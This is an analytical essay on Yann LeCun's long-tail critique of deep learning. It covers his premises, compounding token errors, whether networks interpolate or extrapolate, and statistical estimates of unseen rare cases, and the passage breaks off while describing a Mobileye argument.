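# Yann LeCun's long-tail argument about deep learning

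## What LeCun argues, and the terms the argument uses

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. Deep learning means training neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values, until their outputs fit a set of examples. LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta and later left to co-found AMI Labs, which builds the kind of system he thinks should come next. His long-tail argument is that a system trained on examples does well on common cases but fails on rare ones, and that there are too many kinds of rare case for any training set to cover. He has applied the argument to self-driving cars and to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another.

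### The argument in his own words

LeCun gave the language-model version of the argument in March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman had asked why these models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. LeCun answered that every new token carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers. Developers reduce the risk by fine-tuning, which means collecting questions that people might ask and training the model further to answer those well. He said this works for most questions, "80% or whatever" by his guess, because people ask much the same things. The rest form "a very, very long tail of things that people will ask", too long for anyone to cover by fine-tuning, so the system "ends up being a giant lookup table essentially", able to answer only questions that match what it has stored. LeCun wants systems that can reason and plan.

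He made the same argument in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika in the Winter/Spring issue of *Daedalus*. He stresses that experts have to supply the answers for fine-tuning, which "gets ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens. Outside that range, he says, a system that had seemed very clever fails on some basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

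In the Daedalus conversation, LeCun also limits his claim to pure LLMs, which he says do no searching. In some newer systems, the LLM produces many candidate sequences while a separate network scores them and picks the best. He says these are "no longer pure LLMs". This approach is generally called test-time search, which means using computation when a question is asked to generate candidate answers or steps and select among them. If a system with test-time search solves problems unlike anything in its training data, LeCun can credit the search and keep his claim about pure LLMs. That seems fair, but he had also told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would arrive within a few years and would have a very different blueprint from LLMs. Adding a scoring network to an LLM is a smaller change than that.

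### Three premises and a conclusion

Spoken arguments are loose. Set out in steps, this one has three premises:

- Premise 1: The cases a system will meet in use have a long tail that no training set covers.
- Premise 2: A trained network is reliable only on cases it was trained on and cases similar to them.
- Premise 3: More data, larger models and more fine-tuning cannot make the remaining failures acceptably rare at a feasible cost.

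LeCun concludes that a system should plan with a world model, which is a learned predictor of the next state of the world given the present state and an action. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, contrasts two ways to build a system that acts. One maps the present state straight to an action, while the other predicts what various actions would lead to and searches for a sequence that accomplishes the task. The second kind of system could in principle handle a situation with no precedent, because it works out consequences and does not need a stored response. IEEE Spectrum's *AI and psychology researchers debate the future of deep learning* gives the example of human drivers, who do not have to hit a tree 50,000 times to learn to avoid it.

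The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone, because a world model of LeCun's kind is itself a trained network. If Premise 2 is true of every trained network, it is true of the world model too, and the model's predictions would fail in exactly the odd situations where planning most depends on them. LeCun must also assume that knowledge of how things move and react carries over to rare situations better than learned responses do. This is plausible, since a mattress and a ladder fall off a truck under the same gravity. He thinks the way to get such knowledge is to design the model to predict abstract summaries of a scene that leave out the unpredictable detail, but this still needs to be tested in experiments.

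### The terms, at a hotel desk

Suppose a hotel trains a system on last year's log of guests' requests at the front desk. The training distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that the training data came from. Here it includes many questions about the wifi password, fewer about late checkout, and one about where to store a harp. Say that forty kinds of request make up 80% of the log, and several thousand kinds, most of which came up once, make up the rest. Those thousands are the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what happens. Text also has a long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes training corpora where the frequency of items follows a steep power law, so most knowledge appears infrequently.

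An edge case is a single situation from the long tail that the system was not prepared for, such as a guest who needs to keep insulin cold during a power cut. A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would produce it almost never or not at all. If the hotel opens a ski lift, questions about ski wax are out-of-distribution for a system trained on last year's log. No sharp border separates out-of-distribution cases from very rare ones.

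"Interpolation" is more confusing because people use it in two senses. In the geometric sense, it means predicting inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and extrapolation means predicting outside it. Suppose last year's guests came either in parties of 1 to 4 or in bus tours of 40. If party size is the only input, the hull is the range from 1 to 40. With two inputs, such as party size and hour of arrival, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. In the loose sense, interpolation means doing well on new cases because they are close to training cases, whether or not they lie inside the hull. A party of 41 counts as interpolation only in this loose sense, since it is outside the hull but the desk can treat it like any bus tour. The reverse is true of a party of 15, which is inside the hull but unlike any party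 in the log.

LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that you can break a model with a prompt that is neither in its training set nor among "things that are similar". Premise 2 is therefore about similarity, and to test it, researchers need a measure of similarity that they fix before they look at the results. Otherwise, someone could call a case similar whenever the network gets it right, which would make the premise true by definition. People often sum up LeCun's view as "neural networks only interpolate", but that is not his wording, and he co-wrote a 2021 paper that disputes it, at least in the geometric sense.

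Compositional generalisation, one way to cope with rare cases, is the ability to handle a new combination of parts that each appeared in training. The hotel's log may contain requests in Portuguese and requests for a cot, but no request for a cot in Portuguese. A system with this ability could still handle that request. Many rare cases are probably unusual combinations of ordinary parts, so if networks combine parts reliably, a long tail is much less of a threat than the number of distinct cases suggests.

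Premise 3 depends on the scaling exponent, the power that determines how fast error falls as training data, model size or compute grows. If error is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the amount of training data and α is the exponent, then halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. With α = 0.5, that is four times as much. With α = 0.1, it is 1,024 times as much, and halving the error again takes another factor of 1,024. A system with the smaller exponent still improves with data, but the improvement takes more data than anybody would pay for.

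### Possible prompts and likely prompts

In the interview, LeCun conflates possible prompts with the prompts people are likely to send. He says, correctly, that the prompts used in training are a tiny part of all possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens each, while LeCun puts a model's whole training data at roughly 10^13 tokens. But nearly all of those 10^94 prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so failing on them does not affect ordinary users.

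Fridman asked whether LeCun meant the exact prompt or one that differs from the training data in many parts. LeCun mentioned strings of random characters that, when added to a prompt, make a model depart from its trained behaviour. Fridman objected that the system isn't meant for such prompts and asked about sensible sentences. LeCun described English questions that a model answers well until someone replaces a few words with their equivalents in another language. Fridman pressed him again, asking what fraction of the prompts that people are likely to write would break the system.

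LeCun answered this question by citing the long tail, but he gave no fraction. His 80% is the share of questions that fine-tuning covers, so it gives at most an upper limit on the failure rate. If 20% of questions fall in the tail and the model gets nine in ten of those right, it fails on 2% of all questions. If it gets only one in ten right, it fails on 18%. Premise 1 gives the size of the tail, but only evidence on Premise 2 can show which failure rate is closer to the truth.

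The huge set of possible prompts does matter for attackers who want to jailbreak a model, meaning to get it past its safety training, because they choose the prompt and need only one failure. Random-character attacks are good evidence that fine-tuning can't secure a model against these attackers, but they tell us little about how it handles the questions everybody else asks.

### Earlier versions, and LeCun's own from 2019 to 2026

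The worry predates chatbots, and the computer scientist Hector Levesque stated it in general form in the book from which Nautilus took the text of *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*. He calls a distribution of events long-tailed if it contains events "that are extremely rare individually but remain significant overall". He argues that an engineer who starts with the common cases and works outwards can cover 99.9% of cases and still do badly.

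Levesque's example is a collection of a trillion numbers, nearly all tiny, but with 1,000 in the range of 100 trillion. The true average is 100,000. Someone who estimates it by drawing numbers at random gets 100 after ten draws and about 1,000 after a thousand. After a million draws, an outlier of 10 billion raises the estimate to 10,000. The estimate stays there until a billion draws and looks settled, but then one of the 1,000 huge numbers appears and raises it to 100,000. Levesque asks the reader to treat the numbers as yearly deaths from a new technology meant to deal with a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. Anyone who stopped at a billion draws would expect 10,000 deaths a year and adopt the technology.

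LeCun's rare questions matter because there are so many different ones. Most are harmless individually, unlike Levesque's rare events, which matter because each is enormous. Driving has both features, which may be why the argument took hold there first.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, quotes a 2016 interview in which he had made the point about cars. He said that self-driving cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything unfamiliar, because machine learning relies on the real world resembling the training set. A person who meets a parade can reason that it's best to stop and wait, even without much data on parades. Marcus wrote the essay in August 2023, just after California had cleared the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco;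 within days a driverless car was stuck in concrete. He concedes that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, which weakens his argument a little because it means developers had moved some cases out of the tail. He replies that new cases never stop appearing, and Waymo's record since then is the obvious place to check that claim.

LeCun's early comments on driving were more hopeful. In a 2019 interview with Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun on Autonomous Driving*, he said the approach then closest to working was to constrain the world the cars had to handle. They would run only in a small part of Phoenix with wide roads and good weather, carry expensive sensors, and have everything mapped in advance, so the perception system would have to handle only moving objects and whatever was missing from the map. Character and speech recognition had begun with heavy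 engineering and come to rely increasingly on learning, and he expected driving to follow.

By 2022 he was blunter about data. In ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he says developers build a demo that drives for a few minutes and then plot how much better the car gets each time they double the training set, "and you realize you are never going to get there". His target is less than one fatal accident every 200 million kilometres. This is the strongest form of Premise 3. In the same interview, however, he calls it "entirely possible" that engineers will reach level 5, the industry's term for a car that drives itself anywhere in all conditions, without giving it common sense. They would have to map the whole world and write special rules for the corner cases, and the result would be somewhat brittle. He also says that scaling up networks is necessary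 but not sufficient. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about learning from more data alone, and about the mapping, special rules and brittleness that the alternative involves. A robotaxi service that works well does not refute it if the service relies heavily on hand-written rules and detailed maps.

LeCun and Marcus agree on most of this, though neither draws attention to it. In the ZDNET interview, LeCun says Marcus has never contributed anything to AI, and Marcus responded with a list of his peer-reviewed papers. They disagree about the remedy. LeCun associates Marcus with adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks, which LeCun says he does not know how to do. LeCun prefers planning with a model learned from observation.

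In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich in June 2026, LeCun (2026) concedes more about what engineering can do. He says that with enough resources, one can probably build a machine for any given task, including driving. He now judges intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task with little or no training, which is a different standard from reliability on rare cases. If a company spent ten years and a fortune making its cars safe in every unusual situation, it would fully answer the long-tail argument, but the cars would still fail LeCun's test of intelligence.

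### Errors that compound with each token

LeCun often presents the long tail alongside a piece of arithmetic about the length of answers. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent of one another, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an error rate of 1%, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) works out in disputing the argument, a chain of 100 steps comes out right about 37% of the time. At 1,000 steps the figure is below one in 20,000. On his slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, prints the formula under the statement that such models "are doomed" and calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign.

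LeCun did not mention independence on the slide, but he called it "a very strong assumption" in his interview with Fridman that same month. He included it in the text of his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two assumptions besides independence: that e is the same at every position, and that no error is recoverable. The conclusion depends most on the second of these. If a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each step, the chance of being on track at the end approaches r/(e + r) as the answer gets longer, rather than falling to zero. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that limit is about 91%. Miranda proposes to measure which formula better fits systems that include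 a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model go back and try again.

Models sometimes recover from their mistakes. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter offers a different argument for LeCun's conclusion. A learner that copies only correct behaviour never sees how to recover from a mistake. After it makes one, its own text becomes an unfamiliar input, and each further mistake takes it further from the training distribution. By this account, models should be able to keep writing grammatically indefinitely, because the internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct sentences. Scientific papers should be much harder, because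 scientists correct their mistakes in private. The commenter later became less convinced that the models were doomed.

This rebuilt version applies Premise 2 to text that the model wrote itself, and it's the better argument. The formula adds little to the long-tail case, which is about rare questions rather than long answers. A model can get a one-word answer to an unusual question wrong and write ten correct pages on a common one. The formula also depends on the assumption that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan find that standard training can fail to produce one on some classes of task.

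### Twenty hours of driving practice

LeCun's favourite comparison is between machines and teenagers. In *Learning From Observation*, he writes that many people learn to drive "fairly safely" in 20 hours of practice, while algorithms that imitate human drivers take hundreds of thousands of hours and algorithms that learn by trial and error take millions. At ETH, he added that self-driving companies have millions of hours of recorded driving but still can't use them to train a machine to drive as reliably as the people it imitates. He told an audience at Columbia that the self-driving cars already on the road use methods that "cheat", according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*.

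The obvious objection is that the teenager already has years of experience of the physical world, while a network that starts with random values has none. LeCun counts 16,000 waking hours in a child's first four years. At that rate, a 17-year-old has spent at least 68,000 hours watching things move, fall and collide before learning to drive, and the 20 hours of practice add little to that total.

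LeCun accepts this and says it is his point. He told ZDNET that machines lack "a foundation of background knowledge about how the world works", which people acquire by watching and which lets them learn to drive quickly. He and his critics therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether the gap shows a flaw in the learning method or only a difference in what the learner has seen. Comparing teenagers with machines can't settle that, because nobody has given a machine a teenager's 17 years of experience and then 20 hours of lessons.

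LeCun has also revised his estimate of how much data a child takes in. In March 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, 50 times the text used to train an LLM. On the Brown slides of April 2026 the child's total is about 10^14 bytes, because he now assumes that each fibre of the optic nerve carries one byte per second instead of ten. The training text has grown to nearly the same amount, so by these figures the child has seen only slightly more data than an LLM. His claim that most of what a child knows comes from seeing and touching, and that text leaves much of it out, does not depend on the byte count.

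Also, the comparison measures how fast a learner becomes competent, while Premises 1 to 3 concern how often a trained system fails on rare cases. A new driver can pass the test after 20 hours and still react wrongly the first time they meet a car going the wrong way down the motorway.

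## Geometry: do neural networks interpolate or extrapolate?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that networks that recognise images well are nearly always extrapolating in the geometric sense. They say that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. If Premise 2 were about convex hulls, LeCun's own paper would refute it.

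### Why almost every new case is outside the hull

A point is outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than the same sum for every training point. With a single input, such as the size of a party arriving at the hotel, a new party is outside only if it is the largest or smallest on record, which rarely happens. But if the hotel records 100 measurements for each party, they can be weighted in endless ways, and nearly every new party will have a higher sum than all earlier parties under at least one weighting. It might be fairly large, fairly late and fairly short of luggage all at once, without seeming odd to the staff.

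Balestriero and his co-authors cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is below that. At d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 points, roughly the number of tokens LeCun counts in an LLM's training data.

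This formula seems to apply to a different question, which is how many points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. For a single new point, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that the change comes at around (d/2)^(d/2) points, or about 10^85 at d = 100. The correction strengthens the argument of LeCun and his co-authors, because it means interpolation requires even more points.

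They also tested real images using ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network turns each picture into 512 numbers before choosing a label. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 numbers, 90% did, but this fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They found the same decline in patches of raw pixels.

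The threshold does not predict these percentages. It describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit, and it assumes points spread evenly through a ball, which a network's internal numbers are not. At 30 dimensions, 2^(d/2)/d is about 1,100, so a million training images should have put nearly every test image inside the hull. For a million points at 10, 20 and 30 dimensions, Bonnet and colleagues' limit formula puts roughly 73%, 8% and 0.3% inside the hull. These figures at least follow the right pattern, although the formula, like the threshold, isn't meant for 30 dimensions.

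These test images all came from the same collection as the training images, so the measurements show that ordinary cases lie outside the hull, not how networks cope with unusual ones. They don't answer the long-tail argument, because a network that routinely extrapolates in the geometric sense may still be unable to extrapolate in the everyday sense, to cases unlike those it was trained on.

Balestriero and colleagues infer that the hull can't matter much to accuracy, because almost nothing is inside it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, compared accuracy inside and outside the hull on 109 classification datasets, using older methods instead of neural networks. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.88 inside the hull and 0.82 outside. So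 the hull does carry some information about accuracy in data of that kind. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that a case just outside the hull can be easier than an isolated one inside it, as with the hotel's party of 41 and its party of 15. In practice, the hull is still a poor way to flag unreliable predictions, because in high dimensions it labels most points out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes this problem for models of molecules and materials.

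### Distance along a curved surface

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) has a good example of what the convex hull misses. The GPS positions of all the world's mobile phones, plotted in three dimensions, fall on the curved two-dimensional surface of the Earth. A surface like this, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, is called a manifold. The convex hull of the phones is a solid ball that includes the Earth's core, so a point in the core would count as interpolation even though no phone has ever been there. On a perfectly round Earth, a new phone on the street between two others would count as extrapolation, because the ground curves outwards and puts the phone slightly outside the hull.

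The manifold hypothesis is the claim that, like the phones, natural data such as photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles, bases his account of generalisation on it. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Chollet suggests that the interpolation that matters often takes place on this manifold. If one photograph shows a face turned left and another shows it turned right, averaging their pixels gives a double exposure, while moving along the manifold from one to the other gives a face looking at the camera. A network that has learned the manifold can handle this new picture even if its pixels differ greatly from those of both photographs.

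On this account, a network does well between its training cases and gradually worse farther from them, with no abrupt change at the edge of the convex hull. Chollet calls this local generalisation. LeCun makes nearly the same claim about prompts that are "similar" to the training set.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested both ideas. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and tiny photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). Each network's last layer before the decision had 128 units. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the outputs of those units into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuild the 128 outputs from them, and he passed the rebuilt outputs back to the original classifier. If the classifier's accuracy held up, the compressed version must have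 kept everything the classifier was using.

The networks needed only eight dimensions, and sometimes four, to represent each image, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In a space that small, most of the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. So even by the convex-hull definition, these networks were interpolating when the hull was drawn in this smaller space.

When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two predictors. A test image's distance from the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether the network got it right. Being inside the hull sometimes helped, but not reliably across the networks and datasets.

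The finding about distance is more robust than the one about the hull, because Bonnasse-Gahot also found it in the original 128 numbers, without the autoencoder. An autoencoder's coordinates are partly arbitrary, so a different autoencoder could produce a different hull. A layer that only has to separate ten classes also probably discards most of the information in the picture, so a chatbot's internal activity may not reduce to eight numbers. But part of the distance result may reflect ambiguity rather than rarity. Badly written 4s are common, but one that the network places halfway between its 4s and its 9s is far from the training images and likely to be misread.

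His test images also came from the same datasets as the training images. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a small test in which a network trained on handwritten digits had to read printed ones. It did relatively well on seven of the ten digits and poorly on the others. Similarity was measured by whether a small change to the network's adjustable values would affect its output on two images in the same way, and the network was more accurate on digits that were more similar to the training data in this sense. With only ten printed images per digit, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's. Premise 2 holds up fairly well for small image classifiers if interpolation is understood in the loose sense.

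### What a network does far from its data

Far from its training data, a simple neural network's output continues in a straight line. The most common building block is the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it's positive. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends, and training puts the bends where the data curve. Outside the training range there are no examples to fit with another bend, so the last straight piece continues.

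Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those predictions. In networks of different depths and widths, the predictions became nearly straight just outside the training range. Xu and colleagues also proved that the predictions of extremely wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin.

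Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues along the tangent, it predicts

1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1

which gives 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The error is (x − 1)². At x = 1.1 that is only 0.01, so the network is still nearly right just outside its range, but at x = 10 the error is 81.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran the same kind of test with training examples between −3 and 3 and predictions out to 6 on either side. They compared three types of unit. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly, and all three departed from the curve outside it:

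| Type of unit | What the network did outside the training range |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Carried on at its last slope |
| Sigmoid, which levels off at both ends | Flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the true curve reached 36 |
| GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is standard in the transformer networks behind LLMs | Followed the curve best out to 6, then fell far behind, giving about 1,100 at x = 200 where the true value is 40,000 |

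More examples from the same range don't fix this. When Rocha and colleagues gave a small ReLU network 150 examples instead of 5, its error inside the range fell about eightfold because its bends were better placed. But it had hardly any more bends than before, and all the new examples were still between −3 and 3. This is a small example of Premise 3, except that here anyone can see which examples are missing and collect them.

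Networks with many inputs often fail differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets, using inputs progressively less like the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. They attribute this drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the fixed offsets the network adds at each layer determine the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

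The two findings are compatible. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway predictions to networks whose output can be any number and which don't rescale their internal values, whereas many practical systems bound their outputs or rescale their internal values. Neither type of network computes the right answer far from its data. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant may be the more dangerous failure, because it arouses less suspicion than a wildly wrong number.

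But engineers can plan for a predictable failure. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate the reward for each possible choice, with 1 point for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing blindly loses points on average, so the best constant policy is to decline, and the network tends to drift toward declining as its inputs get stranger. They report good results from this simple method. Declining does little harm at a hotel desk, where a person can be fetched to help, but a car on a motorway has no equally harmless way to decline.

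### When extrapolation works

ReLU networks can extrapolate some functions very well. Rocha and colleagues report that a network trained on the bend and part of each straight arm of the V-shaped function |x| continues both arms with essentially no error. But extrapolation also depends on the training data, even for linear functions. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated these well when the training points spread out in all directions from the origin, and much worse when one input never varied or some inputs were always negative. They connect this to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Such data lacks some combinations of features, so the network may make mistakes on a camel standing somewhere else.

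When the target is curved, designers can build the curve into the neural network. Xu and colleagues did this for finding the shortest route by road between towns. A standard method works outwards from the starting point. For each town, it adds the distance already found for each neighbouring town to the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. It repeats this until the totals stop changing.

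A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, can imitate these steps. The usual kind adds up the values from neighbouring nodes, so its trained parts have to learn to imitate taking the minimum, which isn't a linear function. They can do this within the training range but not outside it. If the designers build the minimum into the architecture, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way did much better on graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths that weren't in their training data.

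Changing the input can have the same effect. To predict how several bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues first gave a network the masses, positions and velocities, and it did badly on masses and distances outside its training range. Then they added, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the separation divided by the cube of the distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. This added no information, since it can be computed from the original inputs, but it made the remaining task linear and the network extrapolated better. The y = x² example works the same way. If the network receives x² as its input, it only has to learn to copy a number, and continuing that straight line gives 9 at x = 3.

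These changes made far less difference inside the training range than outside it. A network with the right structure and one with a good local fit can therefore get nearly the same score on held-out cases from the training distribution, so that test may not distinguish them.

Someone had to know Newton's law to design those inputs. Rocha and colleagues argue that every known repair of this kind requires similar prior knowledge, and that this limits what scale alone can achieve. If they are right, Premise 3 has strong support. But their curve-fitting experiments use tiny networks with a single input, and a large network might learn useful structure from data instead of getting it from a designer. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks can learn such structure by training on large amounts of unlabelled data, and that this training may also give an unfamiliar input an internal representation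 close to those of familiar ones. LLMs are trained on many physics textbooks, but experiments are needed to determine whether they can apply that physics to unusual new cases.

Rocha and colleagues also claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. This seems too strong. The straight-line network was off by 0.01 at x = 1.1, which is close enough for many purposes. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees for such cases, covering both deep networks and polynomials. If the target function is smooth enough, an approximation stays accurate beyond the training region for a distance that depends on how smooth the function is.

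### Every learner has to assume something

A guarantee based on smoothness depends on an assumption, as any such guarantee must. Examples of y = x² between −1 and 1 fit the parabola perfectly, but they fit equally well a function that follows the parabola up to 1 and then continues along the tangent, or one that drops to zero at x = 2. At x = 3 the parabola gives 9 and the tangent gives 5, and no amount of data from the original range can show which is right. A person who answers 9 is assuming that a simple formula continues to hold, while using a ReLU network in effect assumes that the function continues in a straight line.

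The person is right in this case because the example came from an algebra lesson. If the numbers had instead recorded how far a car travelled after pulling away from traffic lights, the network's answer would be right once the car reached its cruising speed. The distance grows with the square of the time while the car accelerates steadily, and along a straight line after that.

People need assumptions as much as networks do. A driver who has never seen a loose horse on the road will still slow down for one, expecting that it may bolt. That expectation comes from years of watching animals, or perhaps partly from evolved instincts. The claim that humans extrapolate and machines don't can only mean that human assumptions fit the world better across a wide range of situations. That may well be true, but a network's assumptions depend on its architecture, inputs and training data.

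The convex-hull result therefore neither refutes nor supports Premise 2, because the premise is about similar cases, and what counts as similar depends on how the system represents them. A map with longer roads than any in training is similar to the training maps for the route-finding network with the minimum built in, but not for the ordinary network. The length of the tail also depends on the representation. A system that represents each odd object on the road as a separate kind of thing has to handle thousands of rare cases, while one that represents objects by weight, speed and hardness may have to handle only a few.

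## Statistical theory: how much data rare cases require

Anyone who knows the shape of a long tail can calculate how much of it a training set will miss. The usual assumption about the shape is Zipf's law, which makes the frequency of the i-th most common kind of case proportional to a power of its rank:

p_i ∝ i^(−b)

The smaller b is, the heavier the tail. If b is 2 at the hotel desk, the tenth most common request comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one. If b is 1.25, it comes up about an eighteenth as often, and the rare kinds of request make up much more of the total. Calculations of this sort can test Premise 1, that no training set covers the tail, and Premise 3, that more data can't fix the remaining failures at a feasible cost. They can't test Premise 2, because each one depends on an assumption about how much a network learns about one case from another.

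### How much of the tail stays unseen

After T requests, the hotel's log probably contains every kind of request with a frequency well above 1/T and lacks most kinds with a frequency well below it. Under Zipf's law, the frequency falls to 1/T at a rank of about T^(1/b). All the kinds beyond rank n together make up a share proportional to n^(−(b−1)), so the share that stays unseen is proportional to

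T^(−(b−1)/b)

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this result for a program that stores every example with its answer and has no answer for anything new, so its error rate equals the unseen share. This program is more or less the "giant lookup table" LeCun described to Fridman. After 10,000 requests, the unseen share is about 0.7% if b is 2 and 17% if b is 1.25. Halving it takes 4 times as many requests with b = 2 and 32 times as many with b = 1.25. A hotel with b = 1.25 would need nearly 100 billion requests to reach 0.7%.

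Premise 1 is therefore literally true for any b, since some cases always remain unseen, but a hotel could tolerate 0.7%. The premise matters more when the tail is heavier.

Hutter also counted how often each word appeared in a sample of about 20,000 words from a book. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once, and a word's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so b was close to 1. At b = 1 the formula gives an exponent of zero, which would mean that more data never helps. But frequencies can't keep falling this slowly forever, because they would add up to more than 100%. If the number of kinds is finite, the unseen share eventually falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The power law applies until then, and it can take a very large amount of data to reach that point.

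### Estimating the unseen share from one-offs

Nobody at the hotel knows b, but they can estimate the unseen share without it. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of logged requests whose kind came up exactly once. Each of these one-offs is new compared with all the other requests in the log, so their share measures how often a logged request was new compared with the rest. The next guest's request will be compared with a log only one request longer, so its chance of being new is about the same. If 300 of 10,000 logged requests are one-offs, about 3% of requests in the near future will be of a new kind.

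*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate that holds for any distribution. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true unseen share, with 95% confidence. With a million samples, it is within half a point, which is still far too coarse for a carmaker worried about an event that happens once in a hundred million kilometres.

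The estimate also assumes that next year's requests come from the same distribution as last year's, so it does not account for the ski lift. The result depends on what counts as a kind of request. If the hotel treats every different wording as a separate kind, nearly all requests are one-offs, and the estimate will be that nearly all future requests are of unseen kinds, even if the system answers most of them correctly.

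### Mobileye's argument about noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a neural network may need much more data than a lookup table. Both work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The company published their essay on its website in May 2026 to accompany *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, which announced tools for finding and recreating rare driving situations. They therefore have a product to sell as the alternative to collecting more data, but their view is older than the product. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), they argued that training a single network to do the whole job of driving can take exponentially more examples than training separate components.

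The 2026 argument concerns a small network with one layer of ReLUs, trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network slightly after each example to reduce its error on that example. Nine in ten examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. Each of these examples is labeled with only one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remaining tenth are rare cases whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each has a single correct answer.

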